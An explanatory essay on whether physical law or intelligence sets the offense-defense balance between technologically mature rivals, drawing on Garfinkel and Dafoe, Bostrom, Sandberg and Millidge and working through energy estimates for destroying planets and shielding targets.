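# Whether physical law or intelligence sets the balance between attack and defense at technological maturity

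## The offense-defense balance and technological maturity

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, compares the effort needed to attack with the effort needed to stop the attack. Technological maturity is the state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physical law permits. If two rivals had both reached technological maturity, would physical facts, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to destroy or shield something, determine how easy it is to attack, or could the more intelligent side still shift the balance?

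Political scientists developed the concept of the offense-defense balance from the late 1970s on. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, recount that the earliest writers meant only how easy it was to capture an opponent's territory by defeating its army. Later writers applied the concept to other aims and other kinds of conflict, most notably attacks on computer systems.

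### A ratio of costs

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the relative ease of attack both by how much each side gets for what it invests and by the advantage of moving first. Most later authors kept only the comparison of investments, and several expressed it as a number. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment at which the attacking state wins. If a state must spend $3 million on forces to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

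The offense-defense balance can be defined without reference to territory as the least an attacker must spend to achieve a stated aim, divided by what the defender spends to prevent it. A conflict is defense-dominant if this ratio is above 1 and offense-dominant if it is below 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found two hidden assumptions in the older definitions. Lynn-Jones's wording implies that one ratio holds at every scale, so that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $6 million must just offset $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this by tying the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so the balance can change as the defender's spending grows. Both definitions also assume that victory is all-or-nothing and that the two budgets determine it with certainty. This assumption fits cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure poorly, because they may succeed only partly or only with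 some probability.

Their own version starts from a function. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S a measure of success, for instance the area of land captured or its economic value. F(A, D) is then the success the attacker can expect from that pair of investments. Economists who study conflict call this a contest success function. For a chosen level of expected success, S*, Garfinkel and Dafoe define a quantity they call the ratio-for-success:

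R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

R is the amount a defender spends, D, divided by the smallest attacking budget that yields an expected success of S* against that defender. A larger R means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones, like Glaser and Kaufmann, defines the balance as 1/R, so Lynn-Jones's 3 corresponds to an R of one third. Garfinkel and Dafoe inverted the fraction so that a rising number would indicate a tilt toward offense.

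They also propose fixing the ratio and measuring how well the attacker does, rather than fixing the attacker's success and finding the ratio. This generalizes a suggestion by Stephen Van Evera to measure the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The second measure fits parity, in which both sides have the same technology and similar resources. With equal budgets, it is F(D, D).

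Neither formula requires investments to be measured in money. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention measuring an investment by the resources that go into it, the military capability it provides, or the loss of well-being it causes. Strategists often care about well-being, but it is hard to observe. Dollars are easy to count, though interpreting them requires extra assumptions. Energy or mass could replace dollars when comparing civilizations that have no common currency.

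### One defender and several aims

The phrase "to reach a stated aim" matters a good deal in the definition. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on its defense, and a neighbor considers what it would cost to seize half the country's territory, seize all of it, or destroy it without occupying anything. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker's aim | Least the attacker must spend | Defender spends | Balance | Garfinkel and Dafoe's R |
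|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize half the territory | $150 billion | $100 billion | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Seize all of it | $300 billion | $100 billion | 3 | 0.33 |
| Destroy it | $20 billion | $100 billion | 0.2 | 5 |

For the same two countries, weapons and border, the attacker's goal determines whether offense or defense has the advantage. Defense has the advantage if the attacker wants to take land, because an invader has to move, supply and protect an army on hostile ground and then keep it there. Offense has the advantage if the attacker only wants to cause destruction, which it can do by bombardment without sending in an army.

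A recent forum essay, The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, contains a similar example with the order reversed. The invented state of Countryland faces a balance of 3:1 if it wants half of mountainous Nationplace but only 1:1 if it wants the whole, because Nationplace's small population would have to spread itself too thin. Taking half cannot be harder than taking the whole against the same defending force, since an army that has taken the whole country has also taken half of it. The ratio for half can still be higher if Nationplace spends different amounts in the two cases and gets less defense per unit of spending from the larger amount. The balance in the example therefore depends on the defender's budget as well as the attacker's aim, a dependence that Garfinkel and Dafoe made explicit.

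The essayist also notes that two rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose Countryland must spend 3 on attack for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defense, while Nationplace needs to spend only 1 on attack for every 6 that Countryland spends on defense. The product of the two ratios is 3 × 1/6, or one half. The essayist calls this product the compound balance and takes a value below 1 to mean that both countries have reason to prefer attack. Technological parity narrows the gap between the two balances because neither rival lacks a technology the other has. Rivals with identical technology and similar resources can still have different balances if one lives behind mountains and the other on a plain.

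Jack Levy, a political scientist, reviewed the literature in 1984 and found that writers used the term "offense-defense balance" for the ease of conquest, the character of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the notion was too vague and broad to be useful in theory. The usual reply is to narrow it. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They read most talk of "the" balance in history as shorthand for the balance between European states trying to take each other's land.

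The reply works, because the ratio has a definite meaning once the aim, the actors and the domain are fixed, even if it is hard to measure. But nobody can then call an era or a technology offense-dominant without saying in which conflict. Attempts to combine the separate balances make the ratio vague again. The essayist at The Course Correct tries a geometric mean, in which one rivalry at 3:1 and another at 1:50 come out at roughly 1:4 overall, but concedes that the right rule is an open question. Claims about technological maturity likewise have to be made for one conflict at a time.

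### What the ratio leaves out

First-strike advantage is what a side gains by moving first with the forces it already has. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating it as separate from the offense-defense balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do so. Suppose that a missile costs a fiftieth of what it would cost to protect a city from it. Attacks on cities are then heavily offense-dominant. But if both sides keep their missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, shooting first does not save the attacker's cities, because the victim keeps a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. If the same missiles sit in the open, where a surprise attack can reach them, the reward for shooting first may be very large, even though the costs of destroying and protecting a city have not changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), lists military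 technology that favors whoever strikes first as a separate danger from technology that makes mass destruction easy for small groups.

The ratio also doesn't measure who is stronger overall. A balance of 3 means that an attacker needs $30 billion to overcome a defender who spends $10 billion. An attacker with $200 billion to spare will still win, despite the defender's advantage. The ratio is easily confused with a well-known military rule of thumb, which Garfinkel and Dafoe mention, that an attacker needs about three times the defender's force at the point where it tries to break through. That rule is about forces at one spot, and a general can reach the required ratio by massing troops there, even if the two armies cost the same.

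Scholars disagree about whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely. Jervis held that it worsens the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. The more easily others can attack, the more reason each state has to attack first. James Fearon suggested that in land war the effect might be nearly the opposite, because an offensive advantage might make the results of war more variable and cautious leaders might then hold back. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states fare best when defense has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and modest forces deter them. As offense gains, the states' welfare falls and then rises again, although war is likely when offense has a large advantage.

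Leaders can also misjudge the balance. Before the First World War, many expected new technology to make war rapid and decisive, and planned accordingly. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage on the Western Front. Leaders' beliefs about the balance shaped the decision to fight, and they learned the actual balance only afterwards. So even if physics fixed the balance for mature civilizations, that alone would not determine how often they fight.

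### Technological maturity

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the clearest reasoning behind the second concept, technological maturity. Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, to mean all the practically useful information that people can pass on to one another. This includes tractors and machine guns, but also language, double-entry bookkeeping and the rules of parliamentary procedure. He then proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Technological maturity is the point at or very near the end of that process.

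The conjecture is about capabilities, and particular machines matter only as means to them. Funding decisions may bring one capability forward by a century and delay another. Bostrom thinks the neglected capability will be developed anyway, either indirectly or because general progress in instruments and understanding has made the direct route achievable with very little effort. On this view, history affects the order in which capabilities are invented, but two civilizations that started from different places would end up with much the same set.

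Bostrom describes two ways this conjecture could fail. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or a technology might be within reach but nobody ever develops it, even though research continues on other technologies. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, if one expects research to stop before the work is complete.

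These doubts affect how likely technological maturity is more than what would be true of it. Someone who thinks no civilization will ever reach it can still ask how attack and defense would compare if two did. The loose phrase "nearly all" capabilities raises a harder problem, because if the missing capability were a weapon or the defense against it, its absence could shift the balance a lot. Assuming that the two rivals are equally advanced helps only if both lack the same capability.

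A civilization may not use every capability it has. Bostrom expects the uses of mature technology to depend on laws, cultures, individual choices and chance, all of which are hard to predict. He thinks the capabilities themselves may be easier to foresee, and he points to what the engineer Eric Drexler named theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and derivation from established physical laws to study systems that nobody can yet build. This method can support definite claims about the weapons of a civilization that does not exist, though Bostrom warns that it will not always give an uncontroversial yes or no on whether a capability is possible.

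### What it means for physical law to set the balance

A thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* helps to separate the effect of physical law from that of intelligence. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. The people in both histories are equally intelligent, but in the imagined one almost anybody can destroy a city. He adds that if a means of destruction has no possible technological defense, and civilization never forgets how to make it, the world stays vulnerable permanently. He thinks nuclear weapons may be an example.

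The example shows that physical facts can change the cost of an attack by a huge factor while intelligence stays constant. But a bomb may now cost more than the minimum that physics allows. Part of the difficulty of enriching uranium is engineering, and a mature civilization might do it far more cheaply.

The claim that physical law sets the balance at maturity means that, for a stated aim, the ratio would stay the same however clever either side became. This is stronger than claiming that two equally clever rivals would cancel each other out, because it also covers the case in which only one of them improves. The ratio could still have any value, and the value could differ for each kind of conflict. For example, physics might make it hopeless to defend cities but also hopeless to attack distant stars.

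Bostrom's sense of technology is wide enough to include some of what we might call cleverness. People can write down and pass on good general doctrines and planning algorithms, so two mature rivals would both have them. The rivals could still differ in how well they handle a particular situation, such as guessing what an opponent will do or finding a gap in its defense.

Using the formula, one would hold the aim, the distance and the defender's budget D constant, give the attacker better planners, and see whether the smallest sufficient A falls. Part of A cannot fall, because lifting one kilogram from the Earth's surface clear of the planet's gravity takes at least about 63 million joules (half the square of the escape speed of 11.2 kilometers per second), whoever does the lifting. A better planner might still use fewer resources to work out how many kilograms the attack needs and where to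 send them.

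## The argument that physical law decides

The claim that physical law sets the offense-defense balance at technological maturity rests on five premises:

1. Technology has physical ceilings, and a civilization can reach them.
2. Rivals all reach those ceilings, so in the end neither has better weapons than the other.
3. Between rivals with equally good weapons, extra intelligence changes little.
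4. The physical asymmetries that remain, such as the energy needed to destroy a thing compared with the energy needed to shield it, consistently favor the same side.
5. The balance that results governs how conflicts go.

If technology stops improving and both sides have all of it, neither can win by inventing something. If intelligence also adds little, only physical facts can determine whether attack takes more or fewer resources than defense. The argument also requires that those facts consistently favor either attack or defense in every kind of conflict, and that the balance affects what happens in actual wars.

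### Whether technology has ceilings

Some physical limits apply to every possible machine. The best known is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, which no object or signal can exceed. A message from Earth to Mars takes at least three minutes, however advanced the transmitter.

The equivalence of mass and energy, E = mc², sets another limit. One kilogram of matter at rest contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or roughly 21 megatons of TNT. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium releases about a thousandth of that. A bomb can therefore never release much more than a thousand times the energy of the same mass of fissioning uranium. A fast projectile can carry more energy per kilogram, but whoever launches it has to supply the extra energy.

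The diffraction limit applies to beams and telescopes. Light spreads as it travels, so a mirror of diameter D cannot focus light of wavelength λ at distance L into a spot with a radius much smaller than

r = 1.22 λL / D

A mirror 10 meters wide that sends infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer to the Moon produces a spot at least 47 meters in radius. However good the engineering, a smaller spot requires a wider mirror, a shorter wavelength or a closer target.

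Physical law also limits computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

People have already reached some of these limits. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, and the best telescopes resolve detail close to the diffraction limit. Other limits may stay out of reach. The essay *The future of growth* discusses estimates by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Seth Lloyd of how long computing power could keep growing exponentially. Krauss put the absolute limit less than 400 years away, but both physicists stressed that such limits rest on assumptions unlikely to hold in practice, such as a civilization that expands at the speed of light. Engineering and cost would probably stop the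 growth much earlier. Two mature rivals might then both stop at a practical limit, and the balance between them would depend partly on building costs.

A physical limit can also constrain less than it seems to. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in principle do a great deal of computing with very little energy. The diffraction limit on how tightly a beam can be focused depends on the width of the mirror, so a civilization that can build a mirror a thousand kilometers wide can focus its beam much more tightly than one with a ten-meter mirror.

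It is harder to say whether physicists know enough to call these ceilings final. In 1890, an estimate of the most powerful possible explosive would have been based on chemistry, at about 5 million joules per kilogram. Nuclear fission releases more than ten million times as much. But that estimate would have described only the best mechanism then known, whereas E = mc² covers energy in every form, including forms nobody has yet found a way to release. A new discovery could easily overturn a limit based on known mechanisms, but to overturn the limit set by E = mc², it would have to contradict relativity, which has survived more than a century of experiments.

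Bostrom points out that ruling out even one scenario counts as a degree of prediction. Physical limits allow this kind of prediction because they rule out certain weapons, even though nobody can list all the ones that remain possible.

That missing list is a problem for the argument. Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future civilizations, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he thinks it is possible to work out the physical limits of war, but he had not yet worked out what the ultimate missile would be. The amount of energy a kilogram contains and the speed it can reach do not determine how well the best possible missile could hide, steer or survive being shot at.

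New physics could also change the answer. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilizations that each occupy a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. Millidge assumes that there are no wormholes, time machines or faster-than-light travel, because any of these would void the analysis. Much of the defender's advantage comes from distance. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees its targets in the Milky Way as they were 2.5 million years ago, and any physical weapon takes longer than that to arrive. A wormhole that opened next to the target would remove both obstacles.

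Millidge's assumption is reasonable, since nobody has evidence that any of these things can be built. A commenter on the forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* went further, arguing that a civilization with a single Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors around a star that captures most of its light, is virtually invulnerable to extinction unless current physics is deeply wrong. The premise about ceilings is therefore fairly secure where it concerns the limits themselves, but much less secure where it assumes we know every weapon they permit.

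### Whether rivals reach the ceilings together

Even if two civilizations are heading for the same technology, one may mature first and be able to disarm or conquer the other before it catches up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the necessary lead a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, paraphrased the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence, and according to a 2020 summary of the book, he thought a lead of months might be enough for the frontrunner to deal with its competitors.

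The reading group argued over historical examples. One participant pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered a large empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had weakened the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. One participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted this. The Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would probably not have disabled it. The United States did not attempt this, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

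In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He concluded that a lead could become decisive if capabilities jumped very fast, especially if the jump surprised everyone else, but that slower change gave little reason to expect a decisive lead. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can defeat or take over a well-chosen part of it, such as the major armies.

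How much a lead is worth depends on how capability grows. If both sides double their capability every year, a side that is one year ahead is always twice as capable as the other. If the growth rate keeps rising, the same one-year lead becomes more valuable. Suppose a side's capability is 1/t, where t is the number of years left before the formula reaches infinity. A rival one year behind has a capability of 1/(t + 1), so the leader is (t + 1)/t times as capable. This ratio is 1.1 when the leader has ten years left, 2 with one year left, and about 11 with five weeks left. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long term, predicts accelerating growth of this general kind once AI can improve itself, and warns that a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage.

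Physical limits eventually halt such growth. Once the leader reaches them, the rival in the example needs one more year to catch up. But the rival has to survive that year, during which the leader's advantage is at or near its greatest.

In economic models, an early lead can fade or grow, depending on the assumptions. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) reports simulations of two competitors developing artificial general intelligence, across a wide range of assumptions. In some runs the competitors converged, because technology spread to the follower or because the leader could not adjust its capital quickly. In others, feedback such as the leader spending its economic gains on more infrastructure passed a critical threshold, and even a modest early lead compounded into extreme economic dominance. The simulations concern economies rather than weapons, but they show that both sides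 can keep investing without reaching parity.

A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported in 2026 that Chinese open AI models trailed the best American systems by roughly three to seven months, while armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. At present, a rival can therefore often copy a capability before the leader has fully deployed it. More capable AI could also speed up deployment.

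Interstellar distance protects a civilization that is behind in technology. An attack takes at least one year to cross each light-year. If one civilization matures 100 years before another that is 1,000 light-years away, its first weapon built with mature technology will arrive at least 900 years after the second civilization matures. The two will therefore be at parity when the attack arrives as long as the lead in years is smaller than the distance in light-years.

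Civilizations that arose independently may well not meet this condition. The Earth took some 4.5 billion years to produce a species with advanced technology, so a civilization on another planet could easily be millions of years ahead or behind. Light crosses the Milky Way in only about 100,000 years. Parity is more plausible between branches of a single civilization, which would start with the same technology.

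The anonymous *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* makes a related objection to Millidge. It argues that asymmetry is the normal case and that assuming equal civilizations makes his result circular. The result is not circular, because two equal rivals might still be able to destroy each other easily, so assuming equality does not guarantee that defense wins. But the objection is right that a result about equals may apply to few actual conflicts.

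### Equal technology and unequal resources

Even if both sides know how to build everything, one may own a single star and the other a million. According to Forethought's essay, such a difference could become permanent if star systems are easy to defend, because whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the most powerful groups during early settlement would keep their power, and if the stars were auctioned, the richest bidders would keep theirs. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. A group with a short lead could therefore claim far more territory than its rivals and keep it even after they acquired the same technology. Wiblin likewise concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

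Rivals with equal technology may still have unequal weapons if their resources differ. By the diffraction formula, a mirror ten times as wide focuses the same light into a spot with a hundredth of the area, which raises the fluence, the energy delivered per unit of area, a hundredfold. Two rivals may have identical designs for the mirror, but the one that has the resources to build a larger version has the more dangerous weapon. Extra resources can also outweigh an unfavorable ratio or change it.

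The argument therefore requires both sides to have equal resources as well as equal technology. This is a legitimate way to isolate the effect of physical law, but it excludes conflicts in which one side reached technological maturity much earlier or settled much more of space.

### Two opposite conclusions

People who accept both the ceilings and parity still disagree about which side benefits. Some think offense wins because destruction is easy, an asymmetry that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has emphasized. Wiblin raised a version of this argument for war in space in his interview with Sandberg. He suggested that an attacker could plan in secret, then throw an object at a planet so fast that the inhabitants would have little time to react, and that even a fairly small asteroid could destroy almost all complex life there. Sandberg noted that some authors think such dangers mean humanity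 should never spread into space, because neighbors able to destroy one another would face a severe security dilemma.

The other view is that defense wins because space is large. Sandberg replied that the attacker still has to hit the target, and while a planet's position is predictable, a spacecraft that maneuvers at random could be almost anywhere by the time a weapon arrives from another star. Millidge reaches a similar conclusion about wars between galaxies in which the defender has prepared.

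Much of this disagreement is about different targets at different distances. Sandberg expects war to be unlikely at some scales but not at others, and says the balance "actually depends partially on physics". He considers lasers, missiles and debris a terrible danger in Earth orbit, where everything is close together. This casts doubt on the premise that physical asymmetries consistently favor one side. The premise therefore has to be tested one domain at a time, using physical facts such as the energy needed to destroy a city or the distance between galaxies.

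The premises about intelligence and about how conflicts actually go depend on the results. Sandberg suggests, for instance, that an attacker who knows more about a target needs less energy to harm it. The amount of energy that intelligence could save this way depends on how much the attack would otherwise require.

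## Whether destroying costs less than protecting

Karpathy (2016), in *Review of The making of the atomic bomb*, wrote that the laws of physics contain "a strong asymmetry in how difficult it is to create and to destroy". He based this on the history of weapons, in which people had only spears, arrows and fire for thousands of years. They then learned to release chemical energy with explosives such as TNT, and later nuclear energy, which he put at more than 100 million times as efficient. That figure is roughly right for fusion but about five times too high for fission. Karpathy added that technology in general keeps raising the destruction available per person and per dollar, which is his favorite explanation for why we see no other civilizations.

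However, an offense-defense balance depends on the cost of preventing damage as well as the damage done per dollar, and a history of explosives provides little evidence about the cost of prevention.

### Why random changes usually do harm

The argument that best supports Karpathy comes from statistical mechanics, which explains the behavior of heat and matter by counting the possible arrangements of particles. Ludwig Boltzmann, one of the founders of the field, connected that count to entropy:

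S = k log W

W measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same on a large scale, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* explains that nearly all possible arrangements of a gas in a box have uniform temperature and pressure. A gas that starts out uneven will therefore almost certainly become even. This is the statistical basis of the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

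The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the same reasoning to useful objects in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*. Only a tiny fraction of possible arrangements are useful to people, so a random disturbance, such as a blow, will probably make an object less useful. When wind, waves or small children move the grains of a sandcastle, almost none of the new arrangements is a castle.

Suppose a machine has 20 different parts and works only if they are in one exact order. Swapping any two parts breaks it. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so someone searching for the working one at a million orders per second would need about 77,000 years to try them all.

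The gap is far smaller if the builder knows the right order. Nineteen swaps can then correct any jumble, and one swap can reverse the damage done by another. Finding the order was the hard part, and a civilization has to do it only once if a copy of the plans survives. The counting argument is therefore strong for blind changes but much weaker for a builder with good plans, which a technologically mature civilization would have for nearly everything.

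Thermodynamics adds almost nothing to the energy a builder needs. Landauer's bound on erasing information implies that ordering the 20 parts takes at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, which is billions of times less than lifting a grain of sand by the width of a hair. Real construction takes far more energy because people have to mine, melt, move and join materials, and better engineering can reduce much of that.

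Entropy is also a poor measure of usefulness. If a 200-meter stone tower collapses, its stones fall about 100 meters on average and release about 1,000 joules of heat per kilogram. That heat raises the entropy of each kilogram by about 3 joules per kelvin. Sunlight that warms the intact tower by two degrees raises its entropy by more than this and leaves it undamaged.

No amount of intelligence can get around the second law of thermodynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the law's limit on the efficiency of heat engines to the speed of light. But the law allows order to grow in one place if entropy grows by at least as much elsewhere. The Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun, so its inhabitants can keep building and repairing.

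### Building, shielding and moving aside

Destroying a thing may take fewer resources than building it, shielding it, or moving it aside and repairing whatever gets hit. Karpathy's sentence does not separate these three comparisons, and the second law of thermodynamics applies directly only to the first.

A shield does not have to stay orderly to work. A random blow will probably break a watch, but a heap of rock rearranged by one blow may stop the next just as well. A shield's strength depends on how much energy its material can absorb before it melts, vaporizes or flies away.

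The energy a target needs to dodge an attack depends on its mass, how far it has to move and how much time it has. Repair involves building, so the second law of thermodynamics applies to it, but the repairer can work from known plans and has to replace only what the attack destroyed.

The cost of building a target affects how much the defender could lose, but it isn't part of the offense-defense balance. For example, a strong box may be enough to protect a vase that took a month to make.

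### The energy needed to destroy a planet

Gravity holds the Earth together. To scatter it permanently, an attacker would have to supply at least its gravitational binding energy, which is the energy needed to move all its matter infinitely far apart. For a sphere of uniform density with mass M and radius R, this is

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth, U is about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or roughly a week of the Sun's full output. The true figure is about a tenth higher because the Earth is denser toward the center. After a much smaller explosion, most of the debris would fall back and form a planet again. Scattered rubble is therefore not the state that a planet's matter drifts into by itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an open question whether the second law covers stars and other systems governed mainly by their own gravity.

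A civilization with one Dyson swarm could collect the Earth's binding energy in about a week. Millidge (2025) imagines an attacker who combines the beams of many swarms across a galaxy to focus about 10³⁵ watts on one region. Such a beam would deliver that energy in about two milliseconds. Millidge gives a figure of 10 microseconds, which is too short by a factor of at least 100.

An attacker could also use a relativistic projectile, an object that moves at a large fraction of the speed of light and destroys by its motion alone. Its kinetic energy is

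E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.9 times the speed of light, the Lorentz factor γ is about 2.29, so each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 28 megatons of TNT. At 0.99 times the speed of light, each kilogram carries about 130 megatons. A rocky asteroid about 11 kilometers across, moving at 0.9 times the speed of light, would have kinetic energy equal to the Earth's gravitational binding energy.

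Killing a planet's inhabitants takes far less energy than breaking the planet apart. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometers across. At a typical impact speed of 20 kilometers per second, a rock that size carries about 3 × 10²³ joules, roughly a billionth of the Earth's binding energy. A 2,700-tonne projectile moving at 0.9 times the speed of light would carry as much, and the Sun emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second. An attacker who controls a star therefore has more than enough energy to ruin a planet's surface.

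### Armor against the power of a star

Engineers can compare heat shields by how much energy they absorb for each kilogram of material destroyed, a quantity that Thermopedia calls the effective enthalpy. Carbon is one of the best materials by this measure, since vaporizing a kilogram takes about 6 × 10⁷ joules. The Moon has a mass of about 7.3 × 10²² kilograms, according to NASA. A carbon shield of that mass would absorb

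7.3 × 10²² kg × 6 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 4.4 × 10³⁰ J

A beam with the Sun's full power, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would boil it away in about three hours. In a year, the beam would boil away 34 times the mass of the Earth. All the planets of the Solar System together, if they were made of carbon, would last about 13 years, while the Sun has fuel for billions of years.

The comparison looks better for the defender if it includes only the energy each side spends. Lifting a kilogram of carbon clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, and the kilogram then absorbs about 60 million joules from the beam. If both sides were perfectly efficient, they would spend about the same amount of energy. Carbon from small asteroids would take less energy to move, which would shift the balance toward the defender.

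But the attacker chooses which site to attack. Suppose the defender has 100 equally valuable sites, shields them equally, and cannot move the shields between them. An attacker who wants to destroy just one site has to burn through one shield, while the defender has had to build 100. The balance for that goal falls from about 1 to about 0.01.

A shield could also survive by radiating the heat away before it vaporized. A surface at 2,500 kelvin radiates about 2.2 million watts per square meter. To radiate the Sun's full output at that temperature, a defender would need a sphere 3.7 million kilometers in radius, about five times the Sun's radius, and some way to spread the heat evenly over it. A good mirror would absorb only a small share of the beam until heat or dirt spoiled its surface.

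Millidge estimates that armoring a critical fixed structure against a beam from a whole galaxy would take "some nontrivial number of solar masses" of material, plus a cooling system stretching over several times the Earth–Sun distance. This estimate may be too low, since a beam of 10³⁵ watts would vaporize one solar mass of carbon in about 20 minutes, and a sphere radiating that power at 2,500 kelvin would need a radius of about 400 times the Earth–Sun distance. Millidge concludes that it generally takes fewer resources to keep moving.

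### Where shielding is cheap

Shields are much more likely to work against weaker attacks on smaller targets, and burial in rock is the most familiar example. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a summary of a study by the US National Research Council, puts the typical depth of most underground facilities at 250 meters. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) concluded that many of the more important buried targets are beyond the reach of conventional penetrating weapons. One or a few nuclear weapons could threaten many of these targets, but not all.

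An attacker can do more damage to a buried target by detonating a warhead slightly below the surface, because more of the energy enters the ground as a shock wave. The National Research Council found that a burst a few meters down reduces the yield needed to destroy a deep target by a factor of 15 to 25. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons*, a 10-kiloton weapon that explodes one meter down has the same effect underground as a 200-kiloton weapon at the surface.

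This advantage soon runs out, because the ground stops a warhead within a few meters. Penetrating 3 meters provides most of the benefit, and the National Research Council found that beyond that, a deeper target requires a larger yield. Under the usual scaling rule for explosions, producing the same shock at twice the distance takes eight times the energy, while a defender can go twice as deep with a shaft only twice as long. The physics of ground shock thus favors digging, at least until the heat of deep rock makes it impractical. Prices may still favor the attacker, since a warhead with eight times the yield need not cost eight times as much.

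Burial also does not protect people who stay on the surface. The National Research Council expected a shallow underground burst to cause practically as many casualties as a surface burst of the same yield. A strike on a bunker under a heavily populated area could kill a million people or more.

Spacecraft use a lighter kind of protection. NASA's *Shield Development* calls a solid slab of aluminum the brute-force approach. A Whipple shield, which the astronomer Fred Whipple introduced in the 1940s, instead has a thin outer sheet some distance in front of the main wall. The sheet shatters the incoming particle, and the fragments spread out before they reach the wall, so no single spot takes the full force. The particle's own speed helps to destroy it, because at 10 kilometers per second each kilogram carries about 50 million joules, several times the energy needed to vaporize a kilogram of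 aluminum.

*Hypervelocity testing of advanced shielding concepts* (Boslough, 1993) reported that a shield with four layers of ceramic fabric was up to 33% lighter than a simple Whipple shield and worked as well at about 10 kilometers per second. The tests also showed that stopping flat fragments takes much more mass in the rear wall than the standard formulas predicted, because those formulas came from experiments with spheres. Millimeter-sized debris still poses the greatest risk of a mission-ending penetration in low Earth orbit, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026).

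The same principle becomes much harder to apply at relativistic speeds. A one-kilogram projectile at 0.9 times the speed of light would turn into a spray of fast particles when it hit a thin sheet, but the spray would still carry most of the 28 megatons. To reduce the energy to 10 million joules per square meter, which would boil off less than a tenth of a millimeter of carbon, the spray would have to spread over a circle about 60 kilometers in radius. If its radius grew by one meter for every ten meters it traveled, the sheet would have to stand about 600 kilometers in front of the target. The particles would also be deadly radiation for anyone behind a thin wall.

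An atmosphere gives a planet some protection without anyone having to build it. About 10 tonnes of air lie above each square meter of the Earth at sea level, as much mass as 10 meters of water. The Moon is covered with impact craters because, as NASA explains, it has no such layer. In 2013 an object about 20 meters across exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT. The explosion injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass, but the city survived. Air would help much less against a relativistic projectile, which would release its energy in a vast explosion overhead, or against a beam at a wavelength that passes through air.

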